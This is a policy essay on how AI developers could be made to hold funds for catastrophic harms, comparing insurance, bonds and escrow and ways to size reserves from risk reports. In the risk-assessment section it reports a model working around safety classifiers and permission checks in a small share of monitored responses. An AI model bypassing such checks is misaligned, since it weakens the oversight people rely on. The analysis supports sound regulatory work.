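A developer that doesn't want to lock up $25 billion could pay a surety a yearly fee for a bond of that size. If the surety has to pay victims, it can recover the money from the developer, so a solvent developer still bears the whole loss and keeps its reason to be careful. The surety loses money only if the developer can't repay it, so it has more reason to check the developer's finances than its safety work.

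For catastrophes, though, a developer's finances are hard to separate from its safety. An accident large enough to use up a $25 billion bond would probably bankrupt the developer, and the surety, as an unsecured creditor, might recover two cents on the dollar. A surety that understood this would either study the accident risk, as an insurer does, or demand collateral. If it demanded the full $25 billion, the developer would tie up as much money as it would in an escrow account and also pay the surety's fee.

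A letter of credit is similar, but a bank makes the promise instead of a surety. Victims can rely on either promise if the surety or bank is financially sound and its finances don't depend on AI. A parent company's guarantee is weaker because one accident could ruin both companies. Several coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up costs later went bankrupt.

### Insurance

An insurer pays claims from its own reserves. Unlike a surety, it normally can't recover the money from the developer, so it bears the loss above any deductible and has a direct reason to monitor safety. It still owes the money if the developer goes bankrupt, but it may refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms, for example through gross negligence. Trout lists such refusals among the tools insurers use to discourage carelessness. A refusal would leave victims unpaid, so a compulsory policy should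 make the insurer pay them first and then seek repayment from the developer.

The rule must also specify who may own the insurer. A developer could insure itself through a subsidiary, known as a pure captive, but Trout would bar this. Unless outsiders put money into the subsidiary, only the developer's own money backs its promise to pay.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) favours a mutual, an insurer jointly owned by its members, which Trout had already proposed. Each member would lose money from the others' accidents and so have a reason to police the others. The paper's precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. But a mutual protects victims only if its members can pay. In the US nuclear liability scheme, reactor owners jointly provide a second layer of about $13 billion, most of which they would pay only after an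 accident. Reactors far from the accident can usually keep selling electricity to fund their payments, but after an AI catastrophe every developer might lose customers and access to capital at once. An AI mutual should therefore collect most of its money in advance.

### Own money or compulsory insurance?

Shavell's 2005 article compares a rule requiring a minimum amount of the party's own assets with a rule that lets insurance make up the difference. Under the insurance rule, a party may go ahead only if

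y − π + c ≥ z

where y is its assets, π the premium, c the insurance cover and z the required amount. If the insurer can observe how careful the party is, it charges a fair premium of p(x)c. The party then chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)z, as though it had z of its own to lose.

In the earlier example, the developer's owners would fund the $1 billion safety programme only if they had $200 billion at stake, so they would have to raise $150 billion of new capital. Insurance with z set at $200 billion would give them the same incentive, and the premium would be about $1.5 billion a year. The incentive is the same because halving the risk would save them a total of $1 billion a year in premiums and their own expected losses. Shavell proves that, when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement.

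The result can reverse when insurers can't observe care, because the premium is then the same whatever the developer does. Suppose z is the full $500 billion. The developer pays about $4.5 billion for cover and has $45.5 billion left to lose. The safety programme would cut the expected loss of the developer's owners by about $0.23 billion a year, compared with $0.25 billion if they had no insurance. They would refuse the programme either way, but the premium makes them slightly less willing to spend on safety.

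A small change like this can matter. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $50 might cause $100 of harm, and a $2.49 precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. With $50 at stake, he takes the precaution because it reduces his expected loss by $2.50. If he paid just 25 cents for insurance, he would have $49.75 left to lose, and he would stop taking the precaution because it would save him less than it cost. Expected harm would rise from $10 to $15.

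Insurance can still do better in that situation if the more important decision is whether to take part. In another of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, however careful people are. It is worth $5 to two-thirds of people and $15 to the rest, so only those who would gain $15 should do it, because the expected harm is $10. An asset minimum must be at least $50 to deter those who would gain $5, but that also shuts out anyone who would gain $15 and has less than $50. Full insurance costs $10, so it deters everyone who would gain $5 and admits everyone who would gain $15 and can afford the premium.

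Insurance is a good way to make an AI developer account for the cost of building a dangerous system, but putting the developer's own money at risk gives it more reason to be careful when no outsider can judge its precautions.

Shavell's model covers precautions that make accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied precautions that make accidents smaller and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity entirely could be best. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from an accident from $500 billion to $200 billion. The owners of a $50 billion developer would gain nothing from installing it, because they would lose $50 billion in either case. The same would be true if they had $200 billion of their own money at stake. An insurer covering the full harm would have a financial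 reason to want the system installed, since it would save $300 billion in an accident.

Shavell adds that companies can borrow against future profits to pay premiums, so compulsory insurance is less likely to keep them out of a worthwhile activity than it is to keep out an individual. He also argues that when a firm's victims are its own customers, financial requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers already pay less for products they think are risky. This supports reserving the fund for harm to people who aren't the developer's customers, although chatbot users may not know enough about the risks for prices to protect them.

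### Bail-in debt

Bail-in debt, as banks use it, would barely help the victims of an AI accident. Suppose the $20 billion the developer owed to suppliers and ordinary bondholders had all been bail-in bonds, and the authorities wrote them off after the accident. The secured lenders would still take $30 billion, leaving $10 billion for the victims. That is only $0.4 billion more than they would have received without the write-off, because the developer had already spent what it borrowed. Converting the bonds into shares would help the victims no more than writing them off, since the bondholders would then own a company that owed $500 billion.

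Even a failing bank needs cash as well as a write-off of its debt. In November 2026 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, approved a plan for bail-in bonds to absorb UBS's losses if the bank neared insolvency. FINMA said a rescue would also need extensive emergency cash from the state, the Swiss news agency AWP reported in *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026).

To pay victims, the developer would have to set aside the money it raised from the bonds. It would sell $25 billion of bonds, put the proceeds in a trust that buys Treasury bills, and pay bondholders more interest than the bills earn. If the trigger were met, the trustee would pay the victims and the developer would no longer have to repay the bonds. Otherwise, the trust would repay the bondholders when the bonds matured. Bondholders would bear the loss, so they would have the same reason for monitoring the developer that bail-in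 bondholders have for monitoring a bank.

The payment and the write-off have to happen together. If the trust paid out but the bonds survived, bondholders would compete with victims for the rest of the developer's assets. If the bonds were written off but the trust money went back to the developer, the company would gain $25 billion from the accident.

### Credit Suisse and a disputed trigger

Investors who lose billions when a trigger is activated are likely to dispute it. In March 2023, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off 16.5 billion Swiss francs (about $17 billion) of AT1 bonds, a type of bail-in debt, during the bank's emergency sale to UBS. The bondholders received nothing, although Credit Suisse's shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

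FINMA relied partly on the bonds' terms, which allowed a write-off after a "viability event". It argued that the government's extraordinary support for the bank was such an event. It also relied on a new emergency ordinance that gave it the power to order the write-off, according to DLA Piper's *Swiss Court Strikes Down AT1 Bond Write-Off* (2025).

In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court rejected both grounds for the write-off, which it said "lacked legal basis" (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the court found that the event in the contract had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements in March 2023, and that the relevant article of the ordinance was unconstitutional. The court revoked FINMA's order but did not reverse the write-off.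 Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) noted that it remained unclear when bondholders might receive compensation, or from whom.

FINMA and UBS appealed, and the Swiss Supreme Court had not decided the case as of October 2026. The government and FINMA contend that investors should have known what the fine print allowed, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. In a separate claim against the state, the court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*).

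American cases have gone against the investors. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reported that a US appeals court refused to hear some bondholders' claim against Switzerland because the country had acted as a regulator and so had immunity. Two former Credit Suisse managers whose bonuses were linked to the AT1 bonds told US arbitrators that FINMA had no legal basis for the write-off because the bank met its capital requirements. The Swiss court had found something similar. The arbitrators rejected the argument, and a New York court upheld their decision in October 2026, according to AWP's *UBS gewinnt laut Bloomberg US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager* (2026).

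More than three years of litigation did not stop the rescue, because cancelling a bond takes only an entry in the accounts. Victims of an AI accident would need actual payments, and a trustee facing a lawsuit over $25 billion might withhold them until the courts had finished. The rule could therefore make payments to victims final. If a court later found that the trigger had not been met, investors would claim compensation from the developer or the state. Since the developer might be bankrupt by then, investors would want to know in advance whether the state would pay.

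The contract also needs a trigger that matches the danger. Credit Suisse was losing deposits fast while its capital ratio still looked healthy, so a trigger based only on that ratio would have missed the problem. Similarly, an AI bond that paid only for property damage would pay nothing if an attack froze the payment system without damaging property. Outsiders may also struggle to check whether a trigger has fired. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reported that the Swiss Supreme Court refused three AT1 investors access to records of FINMA's discussions with UBS. Investors in an AI developer's bonds would depend on logs and test results that the developer would rather keep private.

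### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil propose a version for AI developers. A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, sells the bonds and holds the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called the coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the bond's trigger conditions are met, some or all of the collateral goes towards covering the harm, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond matures.

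A catastrophe bond resembles bail-in debt with the proceeds kept in trust, except that the developer never borrows the money. The collateral belongs to a separate company, so the developer's creditors shouldn't be able to reach it. But if the developer goes bankrupt before an accident, it stops paying coupons, and the cover may lapse while its models are still in use. The rule could require developers to pay coupons a year or more in advance.

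The investors bear the loss, and the developer loses only the coupons and the cost of replacing the cover. The bond can therefore weaken the developer's reason for care, as insurance does when the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is. Reti and Weil address this by making the coupon a base rate plus a surcharge that moves with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of the developer's safety practices. The surcharge has to change during the bond's life because the developer might release several new models before the bond matures, and with a fixed coupon it would need to look safe only when the bond is sold.

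To sell such bonds, developers would have to publish risk measures and submit to outside audits. Reti and Weil count this as a benefit, since investors could then form their own view of the risk. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that developers know far more about their systems than investors do and that a bond can't replace standards, audits and an insurer's assessment. If they are right, the index matters more than the bond, and could also be used to set an insurance premium or the amount required in escrow.

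Hurricane bonds help investors spread their risks because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil acknowledge that AI catastrophe bonds would do this less well. An AI disaster big enough to trigger a payout would probably also cause a sharp fall in AI shares, so investors would lose on both at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but whoever took the other side of the bet would lose even more in a disaster.

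The correlation makes a catastrophe bond more expensive, but the money remains available because the investors have already paid in their $25 billion and the company holds it in assets that don't depend on AI. A developer's shares, by contrast, lose their value in the same disaster that creates the victims' claims.

AI risk bonds are a related proposal, aimed at today's systems rather than extreme catastrophes. Investors' money is again held in escrow to compensate victims, but the developer defines the event that releases it. Independent auditors rate the developer's risk management, and investors use the ratings to decide what return to demand. In the proposal's mathematical model, investors demand a lower return when they expect the system to do more good on average. They also demand less when they are less uncertain about what the system will do, which rewards developers for disclosing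 more.

The proposal relies on investors to punish a trigger that is too narrow or vague, but they have a reason to prefer narrow ones. Let P be the chance that the trigger fires within a year, R the amount the bond repays per dollar if it doesn't, and r the amount a safe asset repays. An investor who doesn't mind risk will buy only if

(1 − P)R ≥ r

If r is 1.04, a trigger with a 2% chance of firing requires R to be at least 1.061, while one with a 0.1% chance requires only 1.041. On $25 billion of bonds, the narrower trigger would save the developer about $0.5 billion a year. The proposal's own model assumes that investors dislike risk, but it also implies that a narrower trigger saves the developer money. A regulator should write the trigger, because victims want one that fires when they are hurt, and neither the developer nor the investors share that interest.

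The instruments can also be combined. Escrow could pay the first losses, so that the developer has its own money at risk even if nobody can judge its precautions. Insurance or a catastrophe bond could pay losses above the escrowed amount. Shares and ordinary bail-in debt should not count towards the required amount, because they may leave nothing to pay out.

| Instrument | Where the money is before an accident | Who bears the loss it covers | Who gains a reason to monitor | If the developer is bankrupt |
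|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Mostly spent on the business | Shareholders, but most of it falls on victims | Nobody new | Victims share what is left with other creditors |
| Escrow | Treasury bills in a trust | Shareholders | Nobody new | The trust still pays |
| Surety bond or letter of credit | The surety's or bank's own funds | The developer if solvent, otherwise the surety or bank | The surety or bank, mainly over finances | The surety or bank still pays |
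| Insurance | The insurer's reserves | The insurer, above any deductible | The insurer | The insurer still pays, if the law stops it refusing victims |
| Mutual | A joint fund, members' promises, or both | All the member developers | The other members | The fund pays, but members may fail to add to it |
| Bail-in debt, proceeds spent | Spent on the business | Bondholders, but victims gain little | Bondholders | Victims compete with fewer creditors |
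| Bail-in debt, proceeds kept | Treasury bills in a trust | Bondholders | Bondholders | The trust still pays |
| Catastrophe bond | Safe assets in a separate company | Bond investors | Bond investors | The company still pays, if the cover has not lapsed |

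## Turn a risk assessment into a required amount

The $25 billion requirement in the earlier examples was an assumption. To derive such a figure from a developer's own assessment, a regulator needs to know how likely each serious loss is and how large it would be. The assessments developers publish today rarely include either number.

### What developers' assessments contain now

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports that cover its models and safeguards together. The February report covered only a few catastrophic risks that Anthropic considered especially salient. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A regulator can't work out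 a yearly probability or a sum of money from either rating.

The rating can also change quickly. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the company's Fable 5 model as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the rating was "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It would be reasonable to require more money from a developer that has become less sure of its estimate, but the rule would have to specify how much more.

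For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a capability level instead. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but not CB-2, the level at which it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. To turn a capability level into a loss, a regulator would also need to know how many people would try, how often safeguards would stop them and how much harm a successful attack would do.

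Other developers use capability levels too. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stopped at measuring capabilities, citing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, which should estimate the likelihood and amount of harm.

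Some figures in the Mythos 5.1 system card look more like probabilities. Anthropic found that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored. If the model gave a billion responses a year, that rate would allow up to 100,000 cases. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task when it did this, so most cases may have caused no harm. A regulator can't convert the rate into dollars without knowing how often such behaviour leads to a serious loss.

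The August risk report comes closer to a formula. In it, Anthropic splits the expected harm from misalignment into several terms, breaks each term into factors, and argues that most of the factors are "low" or "very low". For example, it rates as low both the risk of a severe hidden fault that appears only in certain situations and the chance that nobody would stop the resulting harm. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2% if "low" means 4.5%, but about 0.05% if it means 2.2%. Under one of the formulas below, that difference determines whether a developer must hold $20 billion or nothing.

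An assessment may also omit the losses the fund is meant to pay for. The August report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A customer's use of a model to attack a power grid would be a typical catastrophe that the fund could pay for, but the report does not cover that kind of misuse. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability separately.

The rule should also cover models that a developer uses but never sells. Axios reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model, called Model 2, heavily for coding and data generation. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They find that New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, like California's act, call for risk reports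 on internal use. But developers have significant discretion over what the reports contain, so they could probably comply without stating any probabilities.

Developers also lack a common scale for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several developers measured their risk relative to competitors. Required amounts based on relative ratings would stay the same even if every developer became more dangerous at once.

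Even a clear rating can rest on thin evidence. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer distinguish between capable models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) reviewed the original version of the section, then published a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The rule would have to specify which version of an assessment sets the amount.

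Assessments can also be wrong about the safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological-weapon filters had not been running on some conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An assessment that assumed the filters were working would have understated the risk from those chats for eleven months, so a regulator should be able to correct a required amount afterwards.

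### Models that produce a dollar figure

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks that do give an answer in dollars a year. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first used past attacks and intelligence about hacking groups to estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers barely use AI. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine attack types, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to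 produce a range of totals. Exercises of this kind typically use thousands of draws.

In the models, the AI systems of the time increased expected damage for seven of the nine attack types. The experts agreed fairly well on the chance of success but much less on the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and the damage. They disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable systems. The language models predicted less damage than the human experts did, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

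Disagreements about several quantities compound when the quantities are multiplied. Suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. Tripling the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success raises the total to $2.7 billion, while dividing each of them by three lowers it to about $3.7 million.

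AI developers account for only part of that damage. If the same groups would have done $60 million of damage without AI, then AI adds $40 million, which the regulator would have to divide among the developers whose models could have helped. The spread of results in these risk models also reflects how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies between a normal year and a terrible one. A regulator needs that variation to estimate a tail quantile.

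Expert surveys cover a wider range of risks but are harder to apply to one company. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. On MIT FutureTech's severity scale, catastrophic damage runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Even at $100 billion, the expected loss would be about $2.1 billion a year for each of the 18 kinds of risk.

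A regulator couldn't simply divide these sums among developers. The kinds of risk overlap, since one of them is competition, which can make several others worse. The estimates also cover AI everywhere. An outcome can count as catastrophic because of deaths or lost rights, even if it causes less than $100 billion of damage. The survey is more useful as evidence that many experts consider the risk substantial than as a basis for setting any company's required amount.

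### Expected loss

If a developer could supply credible probabilities and losses, the simplest calculation would be its expected loss. The regulator multiplies each possible loss by its yearly probability and adds the results:

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose a developer reports one possible loss of $20 billion, with a yearly probability of 0.2%. Its expected loss is $40 million a year. If it reports a probability of 0.05% instead, its expected loss is $10 million a year.

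A $40 million requirement is much too small because it would pay for only 0.2% of the damage if the accident happened. It would also give the developer little reason to be careful. At the 4% carrying cost used earlier, holding $40 million costs $1.6 million a year. Cutting the probability of the accident from 0.2% to 0.05% would reduce the public's expected harm by $30 million a year but save the developer only $1.2 million a year.

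Expected loss works better as a yearly fee that the developer never gets back. The same safety improvement would then save the developer $30 million a year, equal to the reduction in expected harm. A fair insurance premium has the same effect. But if five developers each paid $40 million a year into a common fund, the fund would take a century to reach $20 billion. The fee can set the price of cover, but the regulator needs another method to decide how much cover to require.

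### A tail quantile

Banking rules use a tail quantile, set at one year in a thousand. If L is the total loss in a year, the required amount Q is the smallest sum q for which

P(L > q) ≤ 0.1%

At a yearly probability of 0.2%, the $20 billion loss happens in about two years out of every thousand. Any smaller sum would fall short in those years, which is more often than the rule allows, so Q is the full $20 billion. At 0.05%, the loss happens in about one year out of two thousand. The rule allows a shortfall that rare, so Q is zero.

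A small change in the reported risk can therefore remove the whole requirement. A developer that reports 0.101% must have $20 billion in place, at a carrying cost of $800 million a year, while one that reports 0.099% needs nothing. This gives a developer near the threshold a reason to understate its risk. Away from the threshold, the quantile gives a developer no reason to reduce its risk, since cutting it from 0.4% to 0.2% would leave the requirement at $20 billion.

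Banks rarely face such a sharp drop because they lend to thousands of borrowers. Some default every year, and total losses rise gradually from good years to bad ones. If each borrower becomes slightly safer, the one-in-a-thousand-year loss falls slightly. An AI developer's risk may instead consist of a few possible enormous accidents, with little chance of a moderate loss.

A regulator could soften the drop by averaging losses over the worst one year in a thousand. For a single possible loss L with yearly probability p, the required amount would be

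A = L × min(1, p / 0.1%)

At a 0.2% risk, the loss occurs in all of the worst 0.1% of years, so the average is still $20 billion. At 0.05%, it occurs in half of them, so the average is $10 billion. Halving the risk again, to 0.025%, would halve the requirement to $5 billion. The Basel Committee uses a similar average, over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, for the risks banks take in trading. The average removes the jump, but a developer still has to distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 0.025% risk with no history of such accidents to go on.

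The rule must also specify which probability to use when the developer is unsure of the risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. Its most likely estimate is 0.01%, which makes the quantile zero. But the weighted average is 0.109%, which makes the quantile $20 billion. The regulator should require the average, because that is the chance of an accident given what the developer knows. A developer that becomes less sure whether its model is safe may then have to hold more, even if its most likely estimate hasn't changed.

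Connections between accidents also matter, though Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect them. Suppose a developer has ten systems, each with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss. Its expected yearly loss is $40 million whether or not the accidents are connected. If they are independent, two or more will happen in the same year about once in 5,600 years, so the one-in-a-thousand-year quantile is $2 billion. If all ten systems share a flaw that would make them fail together, the quantile is $20 billion. A developer that builds several products on one model is probably closer to the second case.

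### The maximum probable loss for a space launch

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches and requires operators to have insurance or other financial assurance. It sets the amount from a maximum probable loss, which it calculates itself using information from the operator. For harm to the public, its rules count a loss if the licensed activity has at least a one in ten million chance of causing it. The required amount is based on the largest such loss:

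M = the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000,000

For damage to government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. The law also caps the insurance an operator needs for harm to the public at $500 million, or less if that much isn't available on the world market at a reasonable price.

Without the limit, this method would require $20 billion from the AI developer at both 0.2% and 0.05%. The calculation resembles a tail quantile with a threshold 10,000 times stricter than the bank rule's. The FAA's threshold applies to each licensed activity and the bank rule's applies to a year, but the table treats both as yearly probabilities so that the results are comparable.

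| Reported yearly probability of a $20 billion loss | Expected loss | One-in-a-thousand-year quantile | Average of the worst one year in a thousand | Maximum probable loss, without the legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $80 million | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.2% | $40 million | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.05% | $10 million | $0 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
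| 0.001% | $200,000 | $0 | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 0.000005% | $1,000 | $0 | $1 million | $0 |

The maximum probable loss is much harder to reduce by understating the risk, because the developer would have to claim a risk below one in ten million. But real reductions in risk also barely lower the required amount. A developer that cut its risk from 0.4% to 0.001% would still need $20 billion. The amount depends almost entirely on how bad an accident could be, so developers would save money mainly by limiting the possible damage, for example by keeping a model away from power grids.

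The FAA can defend such tiny probabilities better than an AI regulator could. A launch follows a planned path, and engineers can simulate where a rocket might break up and where the debris would fall, then estimate how many people live there. An AI model may run for years in places its developer can't see, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Nobody could show that the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in twenty million rather than one in five million. In practice, the regulator would list accidents it considered credible and estimate the cost of the worst one.

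The legal limit would matter even more than the threshold. If Congress copied the $500 million limit, the fund would cover 2.5% of the $20 billion loss, whatever amount the FAA's method produced.

### A table of tiers

A regulator could avoid precise probabilities by sorting models into tiers and setting a rate for each. A former investment-bank trader proposed such a table in 2026, modelled on bank capital rules. The reserve is a share of token revenue, meaning what a developer earns by selling a model's output, which it bills in small pieces of text called tokens:

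required amount = rate for the tier × token revenue

| Tier | What places a model there | How much of its output has a formal proof of correctness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | It works in one field, within verified limits | More than 80% | 1 to 3% |
| Audited general model | It has passed standard tests and strong outside attempts to break it | Some | 5 to 10% |
| High-capability black box | It can act autonomously, and nobody can verify its reasoning | Little, or impossible to establish | 20 to 35% or more |

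The proposal's percentages are illustrative, not based on an estimate of losses. A developer with $10 billion of token revenue would need to hold $0.5 billion to $1 billion in the middle tier and $2 billion to $3.5 billion or more in the top tier. A $3.5 billion reserve would cover just over a sixth of the $20 billion loss.

The table's tiers depend on how capable a model is and how much outsiders can verify about it. Those are plausible signs of risk, but the tiers overlap. An autonomous model whose reasoning nobody could verify might still pass every outside test, so it would fit both the middle and top tiers. For a developer with $10 billion of revenue, the choice between them would change the reserve by at least $1 billion.

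Revenue is also a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. Anthropic's Model 2 earns no token revenue because the company doesn't sell access to it, so it would need no reserve of its own. A developer that released a model's weights for free would need no reserve for it either, even though it could no longer control who used them. And if a developer halved its prices and sold twice as many tokens, its reserve would stay the same even though its customers were using the model twice as much.

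A second proposal from 2026 borrows from banking to set safeguards instead of reserves. It is macro-prudential, meaning it addresses risks that build up across a whole industry, and it covers the models that developers use internally. It uses three measures: Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (time spent attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and an Alignment Robustness Score. When capabilities grow faster, these measures would automatically trigger stronger controls, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets.

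These measures could also help place a developer in a tier, but a regulator would first have to show that they correlate with losses. Red-team hours are the easiest to count and perhaps the easiest to inflate, since a skilled attacker might find more in ten hours than routine testing would in a thousand. The proposal's industry-wide view also matters for sizing the funds, because a flaw shared by several developers could trigger claims on all their funds at once.

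A tier table in dollars would avoid the problems with revenue. Suppose the regulator estimates that the worst credible payable accident from a class of models would cost $20 billion. It could require developers to hold 10%, 50% or 100% of that sum, depending on the risk level. A developer that moved from the lowest level to the middle one would have to raise its fund from $2 billion to $10 billion, which would cost another $320 million a year at a 4% carrying cost. More levels would make each step smaller. The regulator would have to define the levels itself, since companies may rate the same risk differently.

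This is probably the most practical method for now, because it asks developers for the kind of judgement they already make. It still needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its limit and measured the effect on simulated people. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. If an inconclusive result put a model in the lower tier, a developer could hold less money by keeping a test that had stopped working. Putting the model in the higher tier would give the developer a reason to build a better test.

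## Whether a charge on reported risk makes developers more honest

A table of tiers would give a developer a large financial interest in how it rates its own model. In the example with a $20 billion worst-case accident, the developer must hold $10 billion at the middle risk level but only $2 billion at the lowest. At a carrying cost of 8%, twice the rate used earlier, rating a middle-level model one level too low would save the developer $640 million a year.

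A charge on reported risk would probably make developers put more work into their assessments. It would also make them less candid, unless they had a substantial chance of being caught and enough money to pay the penalty.

### The case for more honest reports

At present, a developer's risk rating has little effect on its finances. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, no law required it to set aside more money. If the change had moved the company up a level in the tier table, the finance director, the board and the shareholders would have wanted to know where the rating came from. The safety team would have had to defend its reasoning to people who don't usually read risk reports, and might have found mistakes while preparing.

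The US Federal Reserve hoped for a similar effect on banks. Its *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) discussed having banks publicly name the capital they needed to cover trading losses. A bank that then lost more than it had named might see its share price fall and its borrowing costs rise, which would give it a reason to name enough. But the Federal Reserve expected banks to worry that investors would take a high figure as a sign of risky trading, so attention from investors can also push the figure down. A board that stands to save $640 million a year from a lower rating will probably question a high rating harder than a low one.

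A charge should also make assessments easier to audit, because the regulator would have to specify what they contain. A rating of "low" is too vague to check, but if a developer reports that 100 groups will each attempt two cyberattacks a year and that 1% of attempts will succeed, an auditor can ask for the evidence behind each number and compare it with other developers' figures. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model their own risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

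An auditor could find missing evidence and bad arithmetic this way, but might not be able to show that the 1% should have been 3%. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of how their models work inside, because training produces the internal structure. So an auditor can't work out a failure rate from the design the way an engineer might for a pump.

The last part of the case is that a regulator can punish a false report. This works well for facts that anyone with the records could check, such as whether Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were running. It is harder to show that a reported probability was false. If a developer reports a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and nothing happens, the figure might still have been far too low. An investigator would need to show that the developer didn't believe the figure, perhaps by finding an internal estimate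 of 1%. A developer that expects such an investigation can avoid writing down the higher estimate.

### The case against

A developer that admits to a high risk already faces bad publicity and closer attention from regulators. The charge would add a financial cost, which the developer could reduce without lying outright.

A developer can avoid reporting a higher risk by not testing for it. Suppose a developer believes its model belongs in the lowest level, but a planned test has a 30% chance of showing that it belongs in the middle level, where the carrying cost is $640 million a year higher. Running the test raises the developer's expected carrying cost by $192 million a year, so it has a reason to postpone the test or pick an easier one. As with inconclusive tests, putting untested models in the higher level reverses the incentive. The same test then has a 70% chance of saving the developer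 $640 million a year, for an expected saving of $448 million a year.

Another way to lower reported risk is to choose the method that gives the lowest estimate. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines how 17 large banks estimated their potential trading losses between 2002 and 2019. Regulators let the banks choose how to simulate the market, how much price history to use beyond one year, and whether to model losses over ten days directly or scale them up from one day. The less conservative options were associated with reported risk that was 10% to 50% lower, depending on the choice. Outside volatile periods, the lower estimates didn't produce frequent errors, so the banks mostly avoided penalties. Banks with little equity were 30% less likely to choose conservative methods.

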